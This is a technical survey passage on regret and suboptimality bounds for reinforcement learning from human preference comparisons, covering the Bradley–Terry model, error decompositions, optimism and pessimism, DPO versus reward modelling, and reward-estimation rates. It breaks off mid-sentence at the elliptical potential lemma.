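# Regret bounds for learning policies from preferences when the reward is unknown

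## What does regret mean when the learner sees only preferences?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to act well when its only feedback is a person's judgement of which of two attempts was better. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on a numerical reward that a designer writes in advance. For many tasks, such as assisting in a household or holding a helpful conversation, designers struggle to write a reward that captures what people want, and comparing two attempts is easier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the approach became decisive in training large language models.

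The theory assumes that a true reward lies behind the person's choices, although the learner never observes it. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how much of this reward the learner loses while learning, compared with playing the best policy from the start. Defining this loss is straightforward with numerical feedback, but with preferences one must first check that comparisons determine the reward well enough for the loss to have a definite size.

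### The episodic decision process

The usual setting is a Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. At each step the learner is in a state, picks an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the step, the current state and the action. One run of H steps is an episode, and K is the number of episodes. The states and actions of one episode form a trajectory τ. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

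In the version that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use, every step yields a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1. The return of a trajectory is the sum

R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … over all H steps,

so it lies between 0 and H. The value V(π) is the expected return of policy π, and V⋆ is the value of the best policy, π⋆. If starting states vary, one compares the two values from the same starting state.

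A language model fits this description. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so the transitions are deterministic. The prompt and the finished response make up the trajectory. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward arrives only at the end, and that one can equally treat the whole response as a single action given the prompt. This choice matters when reading a bound that grows with H, because a 500-token response has a horizon of 500 if each token is an action and a horizon of 1 if the whole response is.

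Some papers drop the assumption that the return is a sum of per-step rewards. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) lets a person score the trajectory as a whole, which suits qualities like coherence that no single step has. The drawback is that the best policy may then have to depend on everything that has happened in the episode, not just the current state.

### From returns to preferences

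The person compares two trajectories and names the better one. The standard account of how they choose is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ serves here as the link function, which turns a difference in returns into the probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of being preferred, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

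Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study a learner that gets one bit of preference feedback per episode. They stress that this bit doesn't show how large the difference was or which steps caused it. The preference also depends on chance, because the person compares two sampled trajectories and the better policy may have produced the worse one.

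The formula uses only the difference in returns, so adding 7 to every return changes no probability and can't be detected from the data. The ambiguity is slightly larger for language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so, as Chen and colleagues note, adding a different constant to the returns for each prompt doesn't change the likelihood of any dataset.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identify exactly what remains undetermined about the reward when the learner has unlimited noisy comparisons between full trajectories, including trajectories with different starting states. Besides rewards for steps that can never occur, the only remaining ambiguity is a form of potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state a number, then adds to each step's reward the number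 of the state it enters (discounted, in their setting) and subtracts the number of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory these terms cancel, except for the number of the first state. If all starting states share one number, every return shifts by the same constant, so the learner cannot distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones by comparing trajectories, even though the per-step rewards may be quite different.

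The noise in the person's choices is useful because the learner can infer how far apart two trajectories' returns are from how often the person prefers one to the other. If the person never erred, the learner could infer only the order of the returns, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Suppose three trajectories have returns 0, 1 and 3. A policy that yields the worst or the best with equal chance has value 1.5, so it beats one that always yields the middle trajectory. If the middle return were 2, the order would be the same, but the second policy would be better. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy Bradley–Terry comparisons are enough to compute an optimal policy in stochastic environments, but noiseless comparisons are not.

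The missing constant does not affect regret. Regret is the difference between two policies' values under the same starting conditions, so any shift common to both cancels, even if it varies by prompt.

### Regret and suboptimality

If the learner plays policy πₖ in episode k, its cumulative regret is

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V⋆ − V(πₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

A comparison needs two trajectories, however, and the learner usually supplies both. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore charge it for the average of the two policies it plays, πₖ and πₖ′:

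Regret(K) = Σₖ [V⋆ − (V(πₖ) + V(πₖ′)) / 2].

The averaged form comes from bandit problems, in which the learner chooses among fixed options, called arms, and no state changes. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, explains the main consequence of this form, which is that the regret in a round is zero only if the learner compares the best arm with itself. That comparison yields no new information, so any comparison the learner can learn from adds regret.

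A more lenient measure counts only the better of the two policies. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) calls this "weak" regret and the averaged measure "average" regret. A learner that compares the best policy with a terrible one in every episode has zero weak regret, but its average regret grows in proportion to K. These names vary between papers, and Pavlovic and colleagues use "weak" for the averaged quantity. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses a third setup, in which one side of the comparison comes from a known reference policy, such as a pretrained model.

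One could also measure the loss by the probability that the person would prefer the best policy to the ones played. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that this measure agrees with the return-based one up to a constant factor if returns stay within a small range. Over a wide range the two must diverge, because a probability can exceed one half by at most one half, while the loss in return can be as large as H.

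Suboptimality is the per-episode loss of a single final policy π̂, V⋆ − V(π̂). A regret bound yields a suboptimality bound with little extra work. If regret over K episodes is at most C√K, where C does not depend on K, then the average loss per episode is at most C/√K. With C = 10, the learner loses at most 1,000 units of return over 10,000 episodes, or 0.1 per episode. Over a million episodes, the bound on the total rises to 10,000, but the bound on the average falls to 0.01.

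To get a single policy, Chen and colleagues pick one of the K played policies uniformly at random, or one of all 2K if the learner plays two per episode. The chosen policy's expected suboptimality equals the expected average regret. By Markov's inequality, its suboptimality is at most C/(δ√K) with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. Bringing the expected loss down to ε takes about C²/ε² episodes, so halving the expected loss takes four times as many.

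Small suboptimality does not imply small regret. A learner can try poor policies in all K episodes and still output an excellent one at the end, in which case its suboptimality is small but its regret is large. Which quantity matters depends on whether the experiments affect anyone, as they do when real users read the trial responses.

Regret is a measure for online learning, in which the learner chooses its own policies, collects fresh comparisons and adapts. In offline learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset and runs no policies while it learns, so there is no running loss to add up, and results concern the suboptimality of the final policy. The difficulty there is coverage, which is how well the data represent the trajectories of the policies under evaluation. If no response in the dataset resembles what a new policy would write, the data offer little basis for scoring that policy.

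### How to read the bounds

Theorists state these results in notation that omits constant factors. Regret is O(√K) if it is at most some fixed multiple of √K, and Ω(√K) if it is at least some fixed multiple of √K. Õ(√K) is an upper bound that also omits logarithmic factors, such as log K or log(1/δ). An upper bound normally applies to one algorithm on every problem in a class. A lower bound means that every algorithm has at least that much regret on some problem in the class, which can show that a dependence is unavoidable.

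The simplest example is choosing among A options with numerical feedback. Chen and colleagues prove that a standard algorithm has worst-case regret of Õ(√(AK)), and they cite a worst-case lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the same algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically in K.

Not every bound has the √K form. Pavlovic and colleagues study rewards and transitions that satisfy only a smoothness condition, and the exponent in their bound depends on the degree of smoothness. In a fairly rough setting (decay parameter 2), their formula gives K^(11/12). This is sublinear, so the average loss still tends to zero, but halving the guaranteed loss takes 4,096 times as many episodes.

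A bound quoted as Õ(√K) may hide a factor that is polynomial in H or exponential in the size of the reward, and that factor can matter more than the exponent of K. The meaning of T also varies between papers. Pacchiano and colleagues use it for the number of episodes, Chen and colleagues for the number of steps, KH, and Pavlovic and colleagues for 2KH, since each round runs two trajectories. A bound can therefore gain or lose a factor of √H without any change in the algorithm.

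Reward scaling is the difference most likely to mislead. Pavlovic and colleagues put each step's reward between 0 and 1, so two returns can differ by as much as H. Pacchiano and colleagues bound a trajectory's score by the product of a limit on the size of its features and a limit W on the size of the unknown weights, and they note in a footnote that the feature limit may depend on H. Part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of units. Dividing every reward by H also divides the regret by H, so H√K on one scale and √K on the other can be the same claim.

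With preference feedback, though, rescaling the returns also changes the data unless the link function changes to match. Suppose H = 100 and two trajectories have returns that differ by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the person picks the better one more than 99.99% of the time. If we divide the returns by 100 and keep the formula, the gap becomes 0.1 and the probability falls to 52.5%, which makes this a different learning problem. Two bounds are comparable only if they are stated for the same range of returns and the same link function.

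### Origins and standard assumptions

The theory began with search engines. In 2009 Yue and Joachims proposed learning from pairwise comparisons inferred from users' behaviour, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the case of finitely many options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (their K counts options, not episodes). The journal version gives the taste of food as an example of a reward with no natural scale. A dueling bandit is a preference-based decision process with a single state. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, later work added states and transitions, beginning with Novoseller and colleagues in 2020, whose guarantee for trajectory comparisons was asymptotic. Pacchiano and colleagues followed with bounds that hold after any finite number of episodes.

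According to Kaufmann and colleagues, nearly all of this work assumes that the reward is bounded and that the true model is in the class the learner considers. Bounding the reward keeps comparisons informative. If returns could lie arbitrarily far apart, some choices would be so close to certain that no realistic amount of data could show how large the gap in returns was.

For the model-class assumption, Pacchiano and colleagues take the score to be a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights, while Pavlovic and colleagues take the reward to be a smooth function of limited complexity. Under both assumptions, some candidate reward is exactly right, so the error in the learner's estimate can in principle shrink to zero. If no candidate is exactly right, more comparisons may only bring the learner closer to the best-fitting wrong reward, and the loss per episode may not shrink to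 zero.

Most analyses also assume that the link function is known, usually logistic, which fixes the scale of the reward. Without this assumption, the scale can't be determined from preferences, because if the returns and the noise in a person's choices grow by the same factor, the choice probabilities stay the same. Real people may not follow the assumed link function, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* relaxes the assumption by letting their choices deviate from it up to a fixed total amount.

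## How does regret split into reward-model error and policy error?

A learner that never sees the true reward usually fits a reward model to the comparisons, then searches for a policy that scores well under that model. The reward model may be wrong, or the search may stop before it finds the highest-scoring policy. Most regret proofs start by separating these two failures with a one-line algebraic identity.

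### The three-term identity

Let V(π) be the value of a policy under the true reward, as before, and V̂(π) its value under the estimated reward. Let π⋆ be the best policy and π̂ the learner's. Adding and subtracting V̂(π⋆) and V̂(π̂) gives

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = [V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆)] + [V̂(π⋆) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The three brackets are terms (i), (ii) and (iii). Term (i) is the amount by which the reward model underestimates the value of the best policy, and term (iii) is the amount by which it overestimates the value of the learner's policy. Both are reward-model error. Term (ii) is the policy error, which compares the two policies under the estimated reward.

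The identity holds for any policy and any reward estimate, however inaccurate. Applying it to each episode's reward model and policy, then summing over the K episodes, gives the total regret. If the learner plays two policies per episode, each episode contributes the average over the two.

If the learner must also estimate the transitions, V̂ depends on both the estimated rewards and the estimated transitions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore further splits the error in the best policy's value into a part due to wrong transitions and a part due to wrong rewards. This second split is unnecessary for language models, because the learner knows the transitions exactly. Policy-gradient methods add sampling errors, and their analyses can have five terms.

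### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Learner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The best policy always gives response A and has value 1.0. The learner's policy has value 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.76, so its regret in this episode is 0.24. Under the estimated rewards, the best policy is worth only 0.70 and the learner's policy 0.82. The three terms are therefore

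- (i) 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30,
- (ii) 0.70 − 0.82 = −0.12,
- (iii) 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06,

and they add up to 0.24.

The middle term is negative because the reward model wrongly ranks B above A. The learner mostly plays B, so it beats the truly best policy under the estimated reward. A negative value is weak evidence of how well the learner has optimised. The policy-optimisation error measures this by comparing the learner with the best policy for the estimated reward, which always plays B and has an estimated value of 0.90. The error is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. It can't be negative, because no policy scores above the maximum. For the same reason, it is never smaller than term (ii), so replacing term (ii) with it gives an upper bound on regret. Here the bound is 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.44, which exceeds the true regret by 0.20, the difference between the model's estimates for B and A.

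A small policy-optimisation error does not guarantee small regret. A learner that always gives B has no policy-optimisation error but still loses 0.20. One that gives A and B with equal probability loses only 0.10, even though its policy-optimisation error is also 0.10, more than the original learner's. The learner can't use this to reduce its regret, because it doesn't know in which direction its reward model is wrong.

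In language-model training, the objective usually includes a KL penalty for moving the policy away from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the identity for this penalised objective. The penalty does not depend on the reward, so it drops out of terms (i) and (iii) and remains only in term (ii). They show that if the learner optimises exactly, term (ii) equals −β times the divergence of π⋆ from π̂, averaged over prompts, which is strictly negative unless the two policies coincide.

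### Why a constant added to the reward cancels

Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, so the reward model fits the data equally well if we add 0.3 to all three estimates in the example. But the terms change from 0.30, −0.12 and 0.06 to 0, −0.12 and 0.36. Term (i) falls by 0.3 and term (iii) rises by the same amount, although the learner knows nothing new, so only the sum of terms (i) and (iii) reflects the quality of the reward model.

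Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, use a form of the sum that makes the cancellation visible. For a single prompt,

(i) + (iii) = Σₐ [π⋆(a) − π̂(a)] × [r(a) − r̂(a)], summed over responses a.

In the example, the probability differences are 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1, and the corresponding reward errors are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. Their products add up to 0.36. Because the probability differences sum to zero, adding a constant to all the reward errors does not change this total.

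Some papers remove the ambiguity at the start by measuring every reward against a baseline. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) subtracts the expected reward of a "calibration policy". *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts the value of a reference policy from the estimation error. Each part of the error then involves a difference between two policies' rewards, which comparisons can in principle determine, and the parts can be bounded separately.

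### Optimism and pessimism

A learner can remove one of the two reward-model terms by deliberately biasing its estimate. It starts with a confidence set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons well enough. The set is wide enough to include the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ.

An optimistic learner jointly chooses a reward function from this set and a policy to maximize the resulting value. The true reward and the best policy are among the available pairs, so the estimated value of the learner's policy is at least V(π⋆). Terms (i) and (ii) then sum to at most zero, so regret is at most term (iii). A learner can also be optimistic by adding a bonus to each estimate so that it never falls below the true value, which makes term (i) non-positive on its own. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) follows this pattern for numerical rewards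 and bounds regret by the sum, over episodes, of the estimated minus the true value of the policies played.

The remaining term is manageable online because the learner plays the policy whose value it overestimates, so the new data correct any large overestimate. Xiong and colleagues quote a lemma that makes this precise when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. It bounds the learner's uncertainty about each new comparison, given the earlier ones. In the standard scaling, where this uncertainty starts at no more than 1, it can exceed one half in at most about 23d rounds, however many are played.

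Preference data compare pairs of responses, and the bonus has to reflect this. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), for instance, the bonus depends on a prompt and two responses and measures how uncertain the learner is about the difference between their rewards.

Pessimism suits offline learning, where nothing corrects an overestimate. The learner estimates each policy's value as the lowest value that any reward function in the confidence set gives it, then picks the policy with the highest estimate. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) explain in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* that the estimate never exceeds the true value, so term (iii) is at most zero. Term (ii) is also at most zero because the learner maximises the estimate. Suboptimality is then at most term (i), the amount by which the pessimistic estimate underestimates the best policy's value.

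The dataset then has to cover the best policy's trajectories well, but it need not cover poor policies well. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) study a learner that observes rewards rather than preferences. They prove that its suboptimality is at most twice its uncertainty, summed along the best policy's trajectories. They call this part "intrinsic uncertainty" and show that no algorithm can avoid it in problems with a linear structure, up to factors of the dimension and the horizon.

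Term (iii) is dangerous offline because the learner chooses its policy using the same estimates that contain the errors. Here is a numerical version of a bandit example from Jin and colleagues. Suppose one option has true reward 1 and 10,000 trials in the dataset, while 99 others have true reward 0 and one trial each. Each trial has noise of standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 99 single trials averages about 2.5, so a learner that trusts the estimates will almost certainly choose an option with true reward 0. A pessimistic learner might subtract four standard errors from each estimate. The good option then scores about 0.96, while the highest of the others scores around −1.5.

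Xiong and colleagues adapt pessimism to preferences by measuring uncertainty relative to a reference policy. In one version of their method, the guarantee against any competing policy depends on how far that policy's average features are from the reference policy's in directions where the data are sparse. This distance is zero when the competitor is the reference policy, so with high probability the learner does at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, even if the dataset is poor.

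### Why the terms are not independent

The gains from improving the reward model and the policy separately do not necessarily add up, because the sum of terms (i) and (iii) weights each reward error by the difference between the two policies' probabilities. An error on a response that both policies give equally often adds nothing to the sum. But the weights change with the policy, so the same error can later add a lot. In the three-response example, optimising fully against the estimated reward reduces the policy-optimisation error from 0.08 to 0 but raises term (iii) from 0.06 to 0.10.

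The same thing happens on a larger scale in language models. Xiong and colleagues describe a reward model that is trained on responses from the starting policy and estimates the true reward well on similar responses. As optimisation moves the policy towards responses that are rare in the data, the estimated and true rewards diverge, and the estimate can keep rising after the true reward has stopped rising.

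When the learner fits its reward model and chooses its policy from the same data, the model's errors and the policy depend on each other, so standard inequalities for averages of independent samples do not apply directly to term (iii). Term (i) is easier to handle because the best policy doesn't depend on the data.

In online learning, the policy also determines which comparisons the learner gets next. Li and Yan show how this can make VPO, an optimistic algorithm, fail. In their example, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0. VPO draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy, and it measures uncertainty relative to a calibration policy that, in the simplest case, always gives the good response. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, how they compare with the good one remains uncertain. Optimism then makes VPO favour the bad responses, so it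 draws them again and compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the learner loses at least 0.5 per episode on the penalised objective until about episode exp(r_max/β)/2, where r_max is the largest reward the learner considers possible. If r_max/β is 20, that is about 240 million episodes. Optimism controls its term in the regret identity here, but the remaining term does not shrink, because the learner collects comparisons that are not relevant to it.

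Drawing one of the two responses from a fixed reference policy does not reliably solve this problem, because if the reference policy is poor, the person almost always prefers the other response and the answer carries little information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. For a problem without prompts, they prove a regret bound that is polynomial in all the parameters.

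Xiong and colleagues choose the two policies differently. The first is the best policy for the current reward model. To explore, the learner picks the second from the policies that could still plausibly be good, choosing the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. Their regret counts only the first policy's loss, so exploration by the second doesn't add to it. The averaged regret defined earlier would also count the second policy's loss.

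### Fitting a reward model or optimising the policy directly

One might hope to avoid the split altogether by not fitting a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for objectives with a KL penalty. The best policy π for a reward r under such a penalty satisfies

r(x, a) = β log(π(a|x) / μ(a|x)) + a constant for each prompt x,

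where μ is the reference policy. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels, which leaves a loss function that involves the policy alone.

Nika and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024. They assumed a fixed dataset of n comparisons, a reward that is linear in d_R known features, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Their rates are as follows, leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage factors.

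| Method | Error with exact optimisation | Additional error after t gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then policy | √(d_R/n) | (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β |
| DPO | d_P/(βn) | (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t |

If we measure regret by the true reward without the penalty, both methods have additional regret of up to β times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. More data does not reduce this additional regret.

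For a fixed β, the DPO error falls faster as n grows. If both feature sets have size d, the DPO term is smaller once n exceeds d/β², which is 10,000 comparisons for d = 100 and β = 0.1. But β can't go to zero in DPO, because the error is divided by it. Nika and colleagues find that the best β is of order √(d_P/n), which brings the DPO error to √(d_P/n). The two errors then differ only in the number of features, so a separate reward model is better when the reward has fewer features than the policy.

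The faster DPO rate at fixed β may be partly due to how the bounds were proved. For the reward-model approach, Nika and colleagues bound the middle term of the identity by zero, but Xiong and colleagues show that this term is negative under exact optimisation. Dropping it could make the reward-model bound looser than necessary.

With approximate optimisation, the first method has additional error from each stage. Fitting the reward model by gradient descent contributes (1 − 1/n)^t, and optimising the policy contributes e^(−t)/β. If n = 10,000, β = 0.1 and all omitted constants equal one, the policy part falls below 0.01 after 7 steps, the reward-fitting part after about 46,000, and the DPO error after about 690,000. The policy stage is so fast because Nika and colleagues use a specially scaled gradient and assume that the policy features have full rank on the data. In general, its speed depends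 on the step size.

### Concentration, optimisation and generalisation

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply the same add-and-subtract method to a different source of error. In their analysis, which dates from January 2026, the learner knows the true reward of every response to its training prompts. Its estimate of a policy's value is imperfect only because it averages over n sampled prompts instead of all possible ones. They split suboptimality on the KL-penalised objective into three parts:

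- Concentration error is the difference between the best policy's value over all prompts and the best value attainable on the training prompts.
- Optimisation error is the difference between the best value attainable on the training prompts and the value the learner reaches on them.
- Generalisation error is the difference between the learner's value on the training prompts and its value over all prompts.

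They assume that the reward is linear in known, bounded features with bounded weights. Their main additional assumption, feature coverage, is that the training prompts reveal nearly all the relevant directions in feature space. Any part of a response's features outside those directions must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

Under these assumptions, a policy that is exactly optimal on the training prompts has suboptimality of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. After t steps of gradient ascent, the bound is t^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2). With stochastic gradients, which use one prompt at a time, it is t^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2). Reducing the optimization error to the level of the statistical error, n^(−1/2), therefore takes about n² steps with full gradients and n⁴ with stochastic gradients. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million steps and a trillion steps, respectively. These counts come from upper bounds, so real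 training may need far fewer steps. The convergence rates are much slower than the exponential rates of Nika and colleagues, who assume a more favourable algorithm and features.

The number of features does not appear explicitly in the bounds of Li, Yi and colleagues. However, the constants depend on how unevenly the training prompts cover the feature directions, and coverage can become more uneven as features are added.

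Their split also loses some cancellation because it takes the absolute value of each part. They prove that if the prompts cover every feature direction and n is large enough, the truly optimal policy is the only one in the region they consider where gradient ascent can stop. That policy has zero suboptimality, yet the concentration and generalisation errors are each still of order 1/√n in general. If the split kept their signs, these two errors would cancel exactly, just as a constant added to the reward cancels between terms (i) and (iii).

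This learner knows the true rewards, so the bounds contain no error from learning a reward from comparisons. A learner with only preferences has that error as well as the error from sampling prompts. The proof by Nika and colleagues includes both, with a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n) for the prompts.

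## How accurately can a reward model be learned from comparisons?

The part of regret that comes from errors in the reward model shrinks only as fast as the learner's reward estimate improves. Theorists understand this rate best when the return is a weighted sum of known features, because fitting the reward model is then logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

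Suppose that d numbers describe each trajectory, such as how many worked examples a response contains and how many sources it cites. They form a vector φ(τ), and the return is R(τ) = θ⋆·φ(τ), where θ⋆ is an unknown vector of d weights. In comparison i, the person sees trajectories τᵢ and τᵢ′. Let yᵢ be 1 if they prefer τᵢ and 0 otherwise, and let xᵢ = φ(τᵢ) − φ(τᵢ′). The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

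P(yᵢ = 1) = σ(θ⋆·xᵢ).

The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that makes the observed answers most probable. It minimises

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(θ·xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−θ·xᵢ)]

over all weight vectors of length at most W. This function is convex, so standard solvers find the minimum. For a language model, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out, φ usually comes from removing the last layer of the pretrained network. The linear theory therefore describes training a new last layer while the rest of the network stays fixed, which is simpler than what developers usually do.

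The natural way to measure the error uses the data matrix Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and the norm ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). For v = θ̂ − θ⋆, this norm is the root-mean-square error of the predicted difference in returns over the pairs in the dataset. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λW²),

where C is a universal constant and λ is a small number added to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, λ can be zero, and the bound is of order κ√((d + log(1/δ))/n). Otherwise, choosing λ of order κ²(d + log(1/δ))/(W²n) gives the same rate.

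The bound halves when the number of comparisons, n, quadruples. The term d is the number of weights the learner has to estimate, so twice as many features require about twice as many comparisons for the same bound. The confidence term log(1/δ) is added to d, so it matters little when there are many features.

To see actual sizes, one needs the constants. For λ = 0, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the bound

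κ √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)) / n).

With 10 features, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound on the typical error in a predicted difference in returns is 0.054κ. If returns never differ by more than 1, κ is about 5.1 and the bound is about 0.28. If they can differ by as much as 5, κ is about 150 and the bound is 8.2, which is larger than any true difference.

### Where κ enters the proof

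The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(z) over all return differences z that the model allows. For the logistic function, 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), which equals 4 when two trajectories have the same return (z = 0) and grows roughly exponentially as the difference between their returns increases.

The proof starts from the fact that θ̂ minimises ℓ, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ⋆). The matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is

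(1/n) Σᵢ σ′(θ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and since σ′ is never below 1/κ, this matrix is at least Σ/κ. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆. A Taylor expansion around θ⋆ then gives

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ⋆) + ∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ + ‖Δ‖²_Σ/(2κ).

Combining the two inequalities and applying Cauchy–Schwarz yields

‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ 2κ ‖∇ℓ(θ⋆)‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The gradient at the true weights is only noise, because it is minus the average of (yᵢ − σ(θ⋆·xᵢ))xᵢ and the factor in parentheses has mean zero. That factor also has variance at most 1/4, and the average of xᵢᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ is d, so the gradient's expected squared norm is at most d/(4n). The typical error is therefore at most about κ√(d/n), and a concentration inequality adds the log(1/δ) term.

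κ arises because the likelihood is flat when the reward gap is large. With a gap of 5, the person prefers the better trajectory 99.3% of the time, and with a gap of 6, 99.8%. Telling these gaps apart takes many comparisons because nearly all the answers are the same in both cases.

This argument gives a looser bound than necessary because it assumes the flattest possible likelihood and the noisiest possible answers at once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of an answer equals σ′, so answers are least noisy where the likelihood is flattest. Analyses that use this fact replace κ with √κ, which reduces the factor from 150 to about 12 when κ = 150. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) obtains such a bound from a likelihood-ratio confidence set. The paper adds that weighting each comparison by its slope removes κ from the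 confidence set, but √κ then reappears in the regret bound.

The factor √(d/n) can't be improved in general. Zhu and colleagues show that, for suitable features and enough data, every method has suboptimality of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem, where Λ limits how poorly the data cover the best policy. Their lower bound does not contain κ, so it does not establish how much of the κ-dependence is necessary.

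The lower bound applies to the hardest problem for each n, in which the best option is only slightly better than the others. Learning can be much faster on a fixed problem. Chen and Tan propose an offline algorithm, Reinforcement Learning with Locally Optimal Weights, whose suboptimality falls exponentially in n, with an exponent that depends on how much worse each other action is than the best one.

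People often rank several responses at once instead of comparing two. A common shortcut, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is to split each ranking into all its pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this still gives an error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) for a fixed κ. When n is large, fitting the likelihood of the full ranking gives a lower variance than splitting it into pairs.

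### From parameter error to value error

Let φ(π) be the expected features of a trajectory from policy π, so that V(π) = θ⋆·φ(π). The reward-model part of the regret identity is then

(i) + (iii) = (θ⋆ − θ̂)·(φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂)),

and by Cauchy–Schwarz it is at most

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ × ‖φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂)‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The maximum-likelihood bound limits the parameter error on the left. The norm on the right measures the uncertainty of the policies' feature difference, and it is large if the two policies differ in a direction the comparisons rarely tested.

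Suppose responses have two features, the number of worked examples and the number of citations. Response A has features (1, 1), response B has (1, 0), and response C has (2, 0). If a person compares A with B 10,000 times, every comparison has x = (0, 1), so the learner estimates the worth of a citation accurately but learns nothing about the worth of a worked example. It can choose well between A and B but not between B and C. If the person then compares C with B four times, the uncertainty about a worked example is still 50 times the uncertainty about a citation, since √(10,000/4) = 50. Another 10,000 comparisons of A with B would not reduce the uncertainty about a worked example.

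Zhu and colleagues use responses A and B to show that an untested direction can also be harmless. Both responses contain one worked example, so the weight on worked examples never affects the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from all features before measuring uncertainty. Without this step, the uncertainty of A alone would grow without bound as λ goes to zero.

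In the offline setting, a learner that picks the best policy according to θ̂ can remain suboptimal by a fixed amount however much data it has. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which this learner's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1. A pessimistic learner's suboptimality on the same problem falls like 1/√n.

Pessimism does not help if the data contain no information about what makes the best option good. In an example from Chen, Chen and colleagues, three trajectories have returns 0, −0.1 and 0, and a fourth has return 1. Only the fourth has a particular feature, and it never appears in a comparison. The pessimistic learner assigns the fourth trajectory a very low return and never picks it, so the learner loses at least 1 per episode, however many times the other three are compared.

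### Why the uncertainties add up to order √K

An online learner can choose its comparisons, and each one reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tests. The elliptical potential lemma turns this into a limit on the total. Let xₖ be the feature difference in episode k, and let

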